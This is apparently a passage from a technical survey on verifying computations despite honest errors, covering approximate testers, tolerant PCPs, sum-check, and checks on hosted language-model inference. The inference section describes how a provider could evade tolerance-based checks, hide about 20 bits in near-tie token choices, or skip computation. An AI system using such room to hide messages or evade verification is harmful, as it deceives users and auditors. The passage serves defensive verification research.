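A real tester can only sample pairs, so it also has to allow for a few large errors among the many small ones. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Rubinfeld dealt with this in the 1990s by changing Coppersmith's argument. The values P(u + v) − P(v) now differ slightly from one v to the next, so there may be no most common value. They take the median instead, which a few large errors barely change. In a version by Kiwi and colleagues, if at most one pair in 6,400 between −4n and 4n fails the relaxed test, then P is within 34ε of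 a linear function on at least 99% of inputs between −n and n.

An honest program thus needs errors below ε/3 to be sure of passing, while the theorem only guarantees that a program that passes is within 34ε on most inputs. These bounds differ by a factor of about 100, and some of that gap may be due to the method of proof.

### Checking over the real numbers

In 1991 Gemmell, Lipton and Rubinfeld, with Madhu Sudan and Avi Wigderson, extended self-correction to polynomials over the rational numbers. They also gave approximate testers and correctors for linear functions, logarithms and floating-point exponentiation. According to Kiwi and colleagues, the 1991 approximate methods still assumed that adding two valid inputs always gives another valid input. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld removed that assumption and covered polynomials, as well as functions with addition formulas, such as the sine.

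*Checking approximate computations over the reals* (Ar, Blum and colleagues, 1993) explains why checkers for exact arithmetic often do not carry over to approximate arithmetic. One obstacle is the lack of a suitable random shift. Modulo 100, adding 12 to a uniformly random number gives another uniformly random number. But if r is uniform between −1,000 and 1,000 and x is 500, a quarter of the values of x + r lie above 1,000, outside the original range. Ar and colleagues work with pairs of distributions that are similar rather than identical. The wider range in the theorem of Kiwi and colleagues serves a similar purpose.

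Another obstacle is conditioning, the sensitivity of an answer to small changes in the problem. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = y = 1. If a program returns x = 2, y = 0, its answer satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. A checker that substitutes the answer into the equations and tolerates errors of 0.001 would accept it, although both numbers are off by 1.

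Ar and colleagues construct approximate checkers for matrix multiplication, matrix inversion, determinants and systems of linear equations. They rely partly on the tendency of independent random terms to cancel, which also helps in a relaxed version of Freivalds's test. Suppose an honest program multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with an error of at most ε in every entry, and the checker calculates exactly. The checker multiplies the program's answer by a vector r whose entries are independently +1 or −1 at random. The errors in one row could then add up to 1,000ε, but by Hoeffding's inequality they stay below 207ε in all 1,000 rows except about once in a million runs.

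The checker can therefore set its tolerance at 207ε. If some entry is off by more than that, flipping its sign in the sum moves the result by more than 414ε, so at least one of the two signs gives a result outside the tolerance, and the test catches the error at least half the time. But a dishonest program can pass every time by putting an error of 207ε into one entry of every row and leaving the rest exact. Random signs make small errors spread across a row cancel each other, but they don't reduce a single error.

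### Tolerances that build up

Hyers's proof works because the permitted errors halve at each doubling. But constant tolerances are awkward in practice because rounding errors tend to grow with the numbers involved. As Kiwi and colleagues point out, a small constant tolerance rejects good programs on large inputs, and a large one accepts bad answers on small inputs. They therefore let the tolerance grow in proportion to |x|^p, where x is the input. For p below 1, the function is still close to a linear one, but the bound on the distance between them increases with p, from 2 times the tolerance at p = 0 to about 4 times at p = 1/2 and about 21 times at p = 0.9.

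At p = 1 the theorem fails. Let f(x) = x log₂(x + 1) for x ≥ 0, and let f(−x) = −f(x). This function passes the test for all integers with a tolerance of |x| + |y|. Yet f(x)/x is about 10 at one thousand and about 20 at one million, and it grows without limit, so no straight line stays within a fixed multiple of |x| of f(x). The test allows f(x)/x to change by as much as 1 each time x doubles, so twenty doublings can change it by 20. Magniez later found a way to test linear functions when the tolerance is proportional to the function's own value.

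Polynomials magnify small errors even under a constant tolerance. In Lipton's method, the corrector for a 2 × 2 matrix multiplies the three answers by 3, −3 and 1, so if each is off by ε, the result can be off by 7ε. For n × n matrices the factor is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which exceeds two million at n = 20. This magnification does not matter with exact arithmetic modulo a prime, because an answer is either right or wrong.

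Arora and colleagues therefore avoid interpolation when they test a program meant to approximate the permanents of matrices with random complex entries. Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov had linked this approximation problem to the power of quantum computers. A k × k permanent is a weighted sum of k smaller permanents, with the first row's entries as weights. The test checks this relation approximately at every size from n down to 2, and checks the 1 × 1 case directly.

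A worst-case bound lets the error grow by a factor of order √(log n) at each size. Even a factor of 2 would compound to about 10³⁰ over 100 sizes, making the final bound useless. But the program is not given the first row when it computes the smaller permanents, so its errors cannot depend on the random weights in that row, and on average they partly cancel. The root-mean-square error, relative to the typical size of a permanent, is therefore added to at each new size rather than multiplied. If δ is the relative error allowed to an honest program, then for any program that passes, this error is at most 2n²δ on n × n matrices, or 20,000δ for n = 100. The bound is useful only if the honest program is very accurate, but it grows only as a power of n.

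The average must exclude a small fraction of matrices, because a program could give absurd answers too rarely for any efficient test to find them. A separate check rejects programs that give overly large answers too often. Unlike Lipton's method, the test cannot correct the errors it finds, so the user learns that the program is accurate on most random matrices but not whether it is accurate on any particular one. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate equality in an interactive proof that can verify a single claimed sum.

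## Written proofs that contain errors

In a PCP, the verifier checks a long encoded proof by reading a few random places. *A Zero-Knowledge PCP Theorem* (Gur, O'Connor and Spooner, 2024) restates the PCP theorem, which applies to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Every claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, however long the proof is.

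A correct proof always passes, and any proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. These guarantees do not cover a proof that contains some wrong symbols when the claim is true.

### How often a damaged proof fails

Suppose a fraction δ of the symbols in a correct proof are corrupted and the verifier reads q positions. The verifier can reject only if it reads a corrupted symbol, because otherwise it sees exactly what the correct proof would have shown and accepts. A PCP is smooth if the verifier is equally likely to read each position. In a smooth proof of N symbols, the verifier reads any given position with probability q/N, so it reads one of the δN corrupted symbols, and hence rejects, with probability at most qδ.

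If the verifier reads three symbols and 1% of the proof's symbols are wrong, it rejects a proof of a true claim at most 3% of the time. It still rejects a proof of a false claim at least half the time, because soundness covers every string a prover could write. The threshold formula for repeated runs then gives 126 runs for an error of one in a million, so the verifier reads 378 symbols in total. Sampling a few steps of an ordinary proof would usually miss a single false step. The encoding prevents this because no string comes close to being a valid proof of a false claim.

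The bound depends on smoothness. Suppose a proof of a million bits has a short piece of 1,000 bits and a long piece of 999,000, and the verifier reads one random bit from each. If all 1,000 bits of the short piece are wrong, only 0.1% of the proof is damaged, but the verifier can reject it in every run. A smooth verifier with two queries would reject it in at most 0.2% of runs. If the same number of errors were scattered at random across the proof, the short piece would contain about one wrong bit, and the first verifier would read a wrong bit in about 0.2% of runs. Smoothness matters when errors cluster, for example because a block of storage fails or an opponent chooses where to put them.

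Short, heavily read pieces are common because the usual way to build a PCP combines two simpler ones and produces pieces of very different lengths. Paradise (2019), in *Smooth and Strong PCPs*, fixes this by copying the short pieces. In the example, the prover would write the short piece 999 times, roughly doubling the length of the proof, and the verifier would read its bit from a randomly chosen copy. Every place is then equally likely to be read, and damage to 0.1% of the proof causes at most 0.2% of runs to fail. A liar gains nothing by making the copies differ, because each copy, together with the long piece, is an alleged proof of the false claim, which the original verifier would reject at least half the time.

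This tolerance covers errors in writing or storing the encoded proof, but not errors in the solution it encodes. As Gur, O'Connor and Spooner explain, a PCP spreads information about the whole solution throughout the proof. In the Hadamard code, which Paradise uses for the innermost layer, changing one bit of the message changes half the symbols of its encoding. So a prover that perfectly encodes a wrong solution produces a string far from any correct proof. For claims in NP, the prover can avoid this by checking the solution before encoding it.

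### Measuring the damage

A PCP is strong if it rejects a damaged proof with probability at least αδ, where δ is the distance to the nearest correct proof and α is a fixed positive number. Paradise proves that every claim in NP has a PCP of polynomial length, with a constant number q of queries, that is both smooth and strong. The rejection rate then lies between αδ and qδ, so a verifier can estimate δ up to a constant factor by counting rejections over repeated runs. Without strongness, a badly damaged proof of a true claim might nearly always pass, and the verifier would correctly accept the claim without detecting the damage.

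A rough measure of the distance to a solution does not help anyone find one from scratch. For a formula made of many conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, someone with an exact measure of the distance to the nearest solution could find a solution by changing one variable at a time and keeping the changes that reduced the distance. Paradise proves that if the measure is accurate only up to a constant factor, it remains NP-hard to satisfy more than a certain fraction of the conditions, even when all of them can be satisfied together.

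### Tolerant testing

Smoothness gives a PCP some tolerance as a by-product. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld made tolerance a requirement in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (2004). A tolerant test must, with high probability, accept any string within distance ε₁ of a valid one and reject any string farther than ε₂ from every valid one, where distance is the fraction of symbols that would have to change. An ordinary property test has ε₁ = 0.

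The test may give either answer when the distance is between ε₁ and ε₂. An honest prover has to keep its error rate below ε₁ to be sure of passing, but a user can conclude only that an accepted string is probably within ε₂. Narrowing the gap takes more queries. Even if the verifier could immediately see whether each symbol was wrong, the threshold formula would require about 17,000 samples to separate an error rate of 1% from one of 5%, and about 276,000 to separate 1% from 2%. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) shows that a test that works for every choice of ε₁ and ε₂ is essentially equivalent to a method of estimating the distance. One can use such a test to find the distance by checking whether it is nearer 1/3 or 2/3, discarding a third of the range, and repeating.

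The gap between ε₁ and ε₂ affects soundness only if a false claim can fall inside it. This can't happen with a PCP, because a false claim has no valid proof for the string to be close to. But if the string is the data that the claim is about, the claim can be slightly false. For example, a tolerant test of whether a list is sorted will accept some unsorted lists.

Sorted lists also show why allowing more failures may not be enough to relax a strict test. Ron describes a standard test that picks a random entry and runs a binary search for its value, starting in the middle of the list and moving left or right. Suppose a list of a million distinct numbers is sorted except that the largest number sits in the middle. Every search for an entry to its right goes the wrong way at the first step, so one misplaced number makes half of all searches fail. Swapping every neighbouring pair in a sorted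 list (2, 1, 4, 3 and so on) also makes half of them fail, but that list would take 500,000 changes to repair, so the failure rate cannot be used to tell the two lists apart.

Parnas and colleagues count pairs of entries that are out of order instead. Suppose they collect M such pairs, using no entry twice, until no more can be added. At least one entry in each pair must change, so the list needs at least M changes. Changing both entries in every pair is enough, so it needs at most 2M. The gap between M and 2M explains the factor of two in their result, which is that the test works for any ε₁ with ε₂ = 2ε₁ + δ. The test estimates M by sampling, with a number of queries polynomial in 1/δ and the logarithm of the list's length.

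Some properties allow no such remedy. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) describes a string that should contain n − 1 copies of a function f and one copy of its inverse g. An ordinary test checks that f(g(i)) and g(f(i)) equal i for random values of i, and that the copies of f agree. A tolerant test has to accept even if all of g is wrong, because g takes up only 1/n of the string. So it must decide from f alone whether an inverse exists, which is hard.

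Fischer and Fortnow construct a property of n-bit strings that an ordinary test can check with a constant number of queries, while any tolerant test needs at least n^c queries for some constant c > 0. *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (2019) raises the lower bound for tolerant tests to nearly n. The designer of a proof can repeat a short piece until it makes up a large enough share of the proof, but someone testing existing data cannot change its format.

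### Errors that depend on the questions

The bound qδ assumes the errors are fixed before the verifier chooses where to read. An adversary that sees the choice first can change one of the three symbols the verifier will read and make it reject every time. A prover that answers questions live could unintentionally make similar mistakes if its errors depend on which questions it receives together.

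*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) constructs a PCP whose verifier tolerates errors in the proof. An ordinary verifier may reject a proof with a single wrong bit, but this one accepts, with probability close to 1, any proof within a small distance ε_Complete of a valid one. It still does so if an adversary looks at the queries and then corrupts a fraction √ε_Complete of the main sets of symbols the verifier reads. Rubinstein needed this tolerance to show that approximate equilibria in two-player games are hard to compute.

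The verifier can do this because it reads far more than three symbols, roughly the square root of the proof's length. The proof consists mainly of values of low-degree polynomials. The verifier reads whole slices of these values, finds the polynomial that fits most of them, and corrects the values that disagree. It then checks the equations strictly. Only the correction step tolerates errors, as when a self-corrector is placed between an untrusted prover and a strict verifier.

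Rubinstein proves robust soundness for strings farther than ε_Sound from every valid proof. For such a string, what the verifier reads almost always differs from anything it would accept in at least an ε_Sound² fraction of positions, so it would still reject if an adversary corrupted half that fraction. The construction requires ε_Complete to be much smaller than ε_Sound, so it again gives no guarantee for strings whose distance from the nearest valid proof lies between the two.

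PCP designers often use robust soundness to reduce the number of queries. Gur, O'Connor and Spooner describe how the prover adds an inner proof for each possible set of coin tosses, showing that the original verifier would have accepted what it read. The new verifier checks a few bits of one inner proof instead of reading everything the original verifier would read. Because it reads so few bits, it again has no protection against someone who changes one of them after seeing the queries.

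### When 99% is much harder than 100%

Allowing a few errors can also change how hard a problem is. In a system of linear equations modulo 2, each equation gives the parity (even or odd) of a sum of unknown bits. If some assignment satisfies every equation, Gaussian elimination finds one quickly by adding equations together to remove the unknowns one at a time. But adding equations also combines their errors. If 1% of the equations are wrong at random, the sum of 100 of them is wrong whenever it includes an odd number of wrong ones, which happens about 43% of the time.

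Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that no efficient algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than 1/2 + ε, even if each equation has only three unknowns. A random assignment already satisfies half the equations on average.

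Håstad's proof uses a PCP whose verifier reads three bits and checks only whether their sum is even or odd. Each check is a linear equation whose unknowns are bits of the written proof. If correct proofs always passed, Gaussian elimination could decide whether a valid proof existed, and P would equal NP. Unless P = NP, a verifier this simple must therefore reject some correct proofs some of the time.

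Håstad's verifier causes these failures by design. The prover has to write out tables of functions that each copy a single bit of their input. A plain linearity test would always accept such a function, but it would also always accept the sum of 100 input bits modulo 2. Håstad's verifier therefore flips each bit of the third input with probability ε before looking up its value. At ε = 1%, a function that copies one bit passes 99% of the time, because only a flip of that bit matters, so completeness drops to 99%. A sum of 100 bits changes whenever an odd number of them flip, so it passes only 57% of the time.

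The theorem limits what a solver can do alone, but a verifier can still tolerate a prover's mistakes. If the prover supplies an assignment, the verifier can sample equations and count how many hold. To distinguish an assignment that satisfies 99% of the equations from one that satisfies 51%, 120 samples are enough for a one-in-a-million chance of error. The theorem also concerns systems in which no assignment satisfies every equation. If the equations are consistent and only the prover's answer contains mistakes, the verifier can find a correct answer by elimination, given enough time.

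Some problems change little when a few constraints fail. *Imperfect Gaps in Gap-ETH and PCPs* shows that, for formulas with three variables in each constraint, approximating nearly satisfiable formulas is about as hard as approximating fully satisfiable ones. An algorithm for the fully satisfiable case yields a randomised algorithm for the nearly satisfiable case that takes as long as the original would on a slightly longer input.

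With two variables in each condition, both cases are easy. *SDPs and Robust Satisfiability of Promise CSP* (2022) notes that the simplest method, which follows the forced consequences of each choice, can fail badly if a few conditions conflict. Other algorithms still satisfy nearly all the conditions. *Robustly Solvable Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015) extends this to every type of condition for which local consistency checks can decide whether a solution exists. If the best assignment violates a fraction ε of the conditions, an efficient algorithm finds one that violates at most a fraction of order log log(1/ε)/log(1/ε). That bound tends to zero with ε, though slowly. Linear equations are, in a sense, the only obstacle to such local checks.

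### Why an honest prover might want perfect completeness

Perfect completeness is also called one-sided error. Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev (2024), in *Hamming Weight Proofs of Proximity with One-Sided Error*, argue that it protects the prover as well as reducing the number of repetitions needed. Their example is Elon Musk's attempt to back out of buying Twitter in 2022, in a dispute over whether spambots made up less than 5% of its users. Suppose Twitter had published a proof that at least 95% of accounts were genuine. If a correct proof could fail for even a few of the verifier's coin tosses, Musk could have searched for those tosses and shown them to a judge as evidence that Twitter had lied. With one-sided error, no such tosses exist, a property that Arnon and colleagues call framing-free security.

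Without a prover's help, a test with one-sided error must examine many accounts. Any sensible test must reject, for some coin tosses, if every account it examines is a spambot. Suppose the only spambots in a network are the accounts examined on those tosses. If they make up less than 5% of the total, the claim is true but the test rejects it. To avoid this, the test would have to examine at least 5% of Twitter's roughly 350 million accounts, or 17.5 million. With a prover's help, the test by Arnon and colleagues needs to examine only one account in each run to detect a share of genuine accounts that is too low by a fixed margin.

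This protection disappears if the honest prover makes mistakes. A single wrong symbol may cause a rejection for only a few outcomes of the coin tosses, but an accuser can choose those outcomes. Smoothness does not help, because the bound qδ applies to random tosses. But the prover of a PCP can look for such failures before publishing. A verifier that tosses r coins has 2^r possible checks, about a billion for r = 30, and the prover can run them all. In the PCP theorem, this number grows only polynomially with the size of the claim.

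If some checks still fail, the prover can use a method that Arnon and colleagues developed for verifiers with imperfect completeness. The prover runs all 2^r checks, records which ones pass, and adds a second proof, with one-sided error, that a large enough share of them pass. This works whether the failures come from the verifier's design or from wrong symbols in the first proof. The shortest version of the second proof has on the order of r² symbols and raises the number of symbols the verifier reads from q to the order of qr + r². Only the second proof has to be free of errors, provided that the first proof does not change after the prover has run the checks.

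## Delegated computation, where one slip ruins an exact proof

A PCP can tolerate scattered errors because its verifier never reads most of the proof. People who hand a large calculation to a rented computer often use an interactive protocol instead, in which the verifier reads every message. Many of these protocols rely on sum-check, a technique from Lund and colleagues' proof for the permanent.

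### Sum-check on a small example

Sum-check lets a prover show that a polynomial's values at all inputs made of zeros and ones add up to a stated total. Take g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁x₂ + x₁ + 2, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at the four inputs are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the total is 13. The verifier could add four values itself, but a polynomial in 40 variables has about a trillion.

The prover claims 13 and sends the polynomial it gets by adding over x₂ alone, g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) = 5x₁ + 4. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 9, add up to 13. It then picks a random challenge, say x₁ = 7, where the polynomial equals 39. To show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 39, the prover sends 21x₂ + 9, and the verifier checks that 9 + 30 = 39. The verifier then picks another random challenge, say x₂ = 20, and computes g(7, 20) itself. Both g(7, 20) and 21 × 20 + 9 equal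 25 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

A prover that falsely claims a total of 14 must send a first polynomial whose two values add up to 14, so it cannot send the correct polynomial, 5x₁ + 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the random challenge lands on that point with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. Over two rounds, it succeeds with probability at most 2/101. For v variables, degree at most d in each, and challenges from a set S, Bitan and colleagues give the bound as vd/|S|, which is negligible when the prime is large.

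If an honest prover with the right total gets one coefficient wrong and sends 6x₁ + 4, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 14 instead of 13, and the verifier rejects immediately. Any single wrong coefficient in this message is caught the same way. Two errors can cancel, as in 7x₁ + 3, which also gives 13. But at the challenge 7 this polynomial equals 52, while the values in the prover's next message, if correct, add up to 39, so the verifier rejects then. The slip would go unnoticed only if the challenge were 51, where the wrong and correct polynomials agree.

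### From one sum to a whole circuit

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to verify computations written as layered circuits, in which every gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe how the protocol works its way down from the output, which is layer 0, to the input. For each layer i there is a low-degree polynomial Vᵢ that equals the gates' values at points that serve as their labels, and that also has values everywhere else. Each layer depends on the one below through a sum over pairs of gates u and v:

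Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, u, v) · (Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v) · Vᵢ₊₁(u) · Vᵢ₊₁(v)].

The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. When z, u and v are gate labels, addᵢ is 1 if z adds u and v, and 0 otherwise. Sum-check reduces a claim about this sum to claims about Vᵢ₊₁ at two random points. The verifier merges those into one claim at a random point on the line through the two points, then moves down a layer. At the bottom layer, the polynomial encodes the input. The verifier knows the input, so it can do the last evaluation itself.

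For a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) reports that the verifier's work grows linearly with L and n but only logarithmically with S. The protocol is therefore doubly efficient for shallow circuits if the wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate its polynomials quickly. It also needs a full mathematical description of the circuit, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt such protocols for calculations that query an oracle.

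Each layer takes at most 3 log₂ S rounds of sum-check. If the messages have degree at most D and the arithmetic uses a field F (here, the remainders modulo a prime), a liar escapes in each round with probability at most D/|F|. Merging the two claims adds at most log₂ S/|F| per layer, so the soundness error is at most

(3D + 1) · L · log₂ S / |F|.

With D = 2, 100 layers and about a million gates, this is 14,000/|F|, or roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a 61-bit prime. But the protocol may take up to 6,000 rounds. A prover that slips in one round out of 1,000 would complete all 6,000 without error only about once in 400 attempts.

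### Why small errors do not stay small

If one gate among a million is wrong, the polynomial for its layer changes almost everywhere. With 20 variables, each of degree 1, the correct and incorrect polynomials agree on at most a fraction 20/|F| of all points. Soundness depends on this, because the verifier checks each layer at only one random point and must still detect a single forged gate.

An honest mistake can also make the verifier reject a correct output. Suppose a faulty gate's value is later multiplied by zero, so the output is still correct. The protocol still produces a claim about the faulty layer at a random point. That claim almost certainly disagrees with the layer below, so the verifier rejects.

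Relaxing the comparison doesn't help, because a small error modulo a prime does not stay small. If the verifier accepted sums within 3 of the target, 6x₁ + 4 would pass the first check. But at the challenge 7, its value is 46 instead of 39, so the prover's correct next message misses by 7. The discrepancy is equally likely to be any number modulo 101, so it falls within the tolerance for only 7 of the 101 possible challenges. The verifier would therefore still reject most proofs with an honest slip, while a liar would have more challenges that let a false proof pass.

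### Checking each message before sending it

The prover can instead run the verifier's addition check on each message before sending it, and recompute any message that fails. The check takes only a few additions. It catches every message with a single wrong coefficient, and all but about one in |F| messages with random coefficients. If the slips are random and do not recur on recomputation, this prevents nearly all of the failures in the 6,000 rounds. As with a self-corrector, soundness is unaffected. This analysis is an inference from the protocol's rules, not a published result.

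Errors that cancel, as in 7x₁ + 3, still get through. So does a wrong initial claim if the messages carry the same error. For example, if the prover miscalculates g(1, 1) as 7, it claims a total of 14. Its first message, computed from the same wrong value, is 6x₁ + 4, which adds up to the claimed 14. The later messages are also consistent, so the verifier finds the error only when it computes g(7, 20) itself and gets 25, while the prover's polynomial gives 64.

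The verifier is right to reject the false claim, but the prover could have found the mistake in advance by running the whole protocol itself with its own random challenges, including the final evaluation of g. This check takes about as much computation as a second proof. It would also miss a corrupted input, because the prover would use the same corrupted copy in the final evaluation.

### When honest machines disagree

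Neural networks pose a different problem, because honest machines running the same model routinely get slightly different results. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot see whether the provider ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. Running the advertised model again elsewhere does not settle which one the provider ran, because the results may differ even if the provider was honest.

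The cause is floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add in a different order depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once.

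*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of GPU and found that the results of a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, differed by about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ on average. The differences did not build up as the calculation went deeper. They can still change the text a language model produces, because it writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and each choice influences all later ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model always picked the most likely token but still gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

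### Exact integers inside the proof

One solution is to replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the model has exactly one correct output, which ordinary sum-check can verify. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such a version of several open models, specifying each rounding step and each random choice of token.

Proving the floating-point operations exactly would take far longer, because the proof has to cover the exponents and rounding of every operation. For a single block of a 14-billion-parameter model and a single token, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates a proving time of 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with 95.46 seconds for integers. Such a proof would also have to fix one order of additions, so the verifier would still reject honest machines that add in a different order.

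On one GPU, Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and the soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³.

However, the integer model is less accurate. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than that of the standard 16-bit version. A common 8-bit compression raises perplexity by only 0.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the integer model scores 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

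The provider also has to serve the integer model to its customers. The original and integer models rank the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, a 20-token reply from the original would match the integer model's only about 5% of the time. For FlashProve, a similar system from Anthropic, Solberg reports differences at only 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

A provider that keeps serving the floating-point model would sometimes have no valid proof for an honest reply. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that these completeness failures could also reveal secrets, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden calculations.

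### Tolerance inside the proof

The alternative is to keep the floating-point model and accept small differences. Bitan and colleagues allow such differences in sum-check by using real or complex numbers, which can be close to each other in a meaningful sense, instead of remainders modulo a prime. But this lets a dishonest prover reduce its error gradually.

Suppose the claimed total is too high by 1, and the challenges are random numbers between 0 and 1. The lying prover adds x₁ to the correct first polynomial, which raises the sum of its values at 0 and 1 by exactly 1, so it matches the false total. After the challenge r₁, the claim is off by only r₁. Repeating this for 20 variables leaves an error of r₁r₂…r₂₀, which is typically about three billionths. The verifier's final tolerance must be smaller than this error to catch the lie, so an honest prover must compute to much greater precision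 than the accuracy it is trying to prove.

Das and colleagues extend the method to whole circuits. They choose the tolerances by working backward from the input layer, so that a large error in the output almost certainly stays too large to pass at every later step. The number of extra digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. For the earlier example of 100 layers and a million gates, their bounds require as many as 80,000 decimal digits to reach a soundness error of 1%, compared with about seven in ordinary 32-bit floating point. Fewer digits might be enough in practice, since the bounds give a sufficient precision rather than a necessary one.

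*Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, translating a numerical computation into equations that need to hold only approximately. It reports improvements of several orders of magnitude over natural baselines.

### Running the model again

A verifier that has the model's weights can run the model and compare results instead of checking a proof. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and verifier share the random seed used to choose tokens. The provider adds noise generated from the seed to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier reproduces the noise and measures how far the provider's token falls below its own choice. It averages this shortfall over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest machines.

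Honest machines chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When Karvonen and colleagues compressed the weights to 4 bits, the test could tell the result from the honest model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compressing only the model's stored memory of the conversation to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a model changed this slightly often still produces over 95% of the same tokens. The provider does no extra work. The verifier can process a finished reply in one pass, often at three to five times the throughput of generation, and needs to check only a sample of replies.

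The tolerance has to cover every kind of machine an honest provider might use. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance using two types of GPU together. The test then no longer reliably detected a slight increase in the randomness of the output, or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. Either using the same hardware as the provider or giving more weight to rare, large deviations restored detection.

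Yao and colleagues compare individual operations instead of tokens. A challenger reruns the calculation, and if the results differ too much, the two sides narrow the dispute down to a single operation, as Bob does when he challenges Alice's count of primes. If the provider's result for that operation lies outside a worst-case bound on rounding error, that can settle the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and applies a tolerance based on measured differences between GPUs. For language models, this tolerance is 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bound. None of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Recording the calculation added 0.3% to the running time.

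Song's system is for providers that keep their weights secret. The provider runs the floating-point model as usual, commits to the intermediate results, and then proves that a random sample of steps is correct to within rounding error. Each check starts from the provider's recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up across steps. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest results fell outside the tolerance.

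### What fits inside the tolerance

As with other relaxed checks, how much a provider can hide depends on how many false values it needs. A provider that compresses the model to save money has to alter nearly every calculation, so the evidence accumulates with each token. Changing one word, however, may take only one false token. If honest machines disagree on 2% of tokens, a provider might be able to choose between two plausible tokens at about 20 places in a 1,000-token reply, which could change the wording slightly or carry around 20 bits of hidden information.

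The same problem affects model files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines compressed weights that differ slightly depending on which machine rebuilds them. The room for hidden changes grows with the range of machines the verifier has to allow.

Yao and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the model and the tolerances and tried to change the chosen token by adding small errors to many operations. The attacker succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter model against the worst-case bounds, and in up to 2.4% against a tighter statistical version. It never succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when Yao and colleagues tripled them.

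The failed attacks still narrowed the target token's deficit by an average of about 0.8 on the model's logarithmic scale, enough to overturn a lead of 2.2 to 1 in probability. The targets were chosen at random from large slices of the vocabulary, so the experiment would rarely have tested a close runner-up. A provider could probably still decide some near-ties.

Sampling tolerates more errors than an exact proof does. By default, Song's guarantee covers only replies in which at least half the computational work or at least half the tokens are wrong. Lowering both thresholds to 10% increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

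No threshold can detect every shortcut, because some change the results by less than rounding does. A model gives almost no weight to many parts of a long text, and a provider could skip some of them. Song estimates that a provider that knew exactly which parts to skip could avoid 12–15% of the computation on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the provider has to record one more intermediate quantity, these figures fall to 6–8% and 19–37%.

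## Quantum provers, whose hardware is always noisy

A provider can avoid rounding errors by running a model on integers, but a quantum computer has no such exact mode. It stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Heat, stray fields and imprecise control constantly disturb them. *Verification Meets Calibration* (Acalapati, Kashefi and Gustiani, 2026) cites error rates of around one in 100,000 for single-qubit operations on Quantinuum's H1-1, an unusually accurate processor. *Optimizing Resource Costs* (van Dam, van Hooft and Wehner, 2026) assumes error rates of 1% for single-qubit operations and 5% for two-qubit operations on a quantum computer linked to a customer by optical fibre.

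Most customers use quantum computers remotely, and they cannot check the results by redoing the work on an ordinary computer. A second quantum computer is little help, because programs have to be tailored to each machine's noise. Abdul Sater and Ollivier argue in *Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (2026) that this prevents meaningful comparisons. Customers therefore need a proof system, but most early ones assumed perfect hardware. Leichtle, Music and colleagues point out in *Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (2021) that these systems would constantly abort on real devices because they treat every imperfection as an attack.

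### Tests the prover cannot recognise

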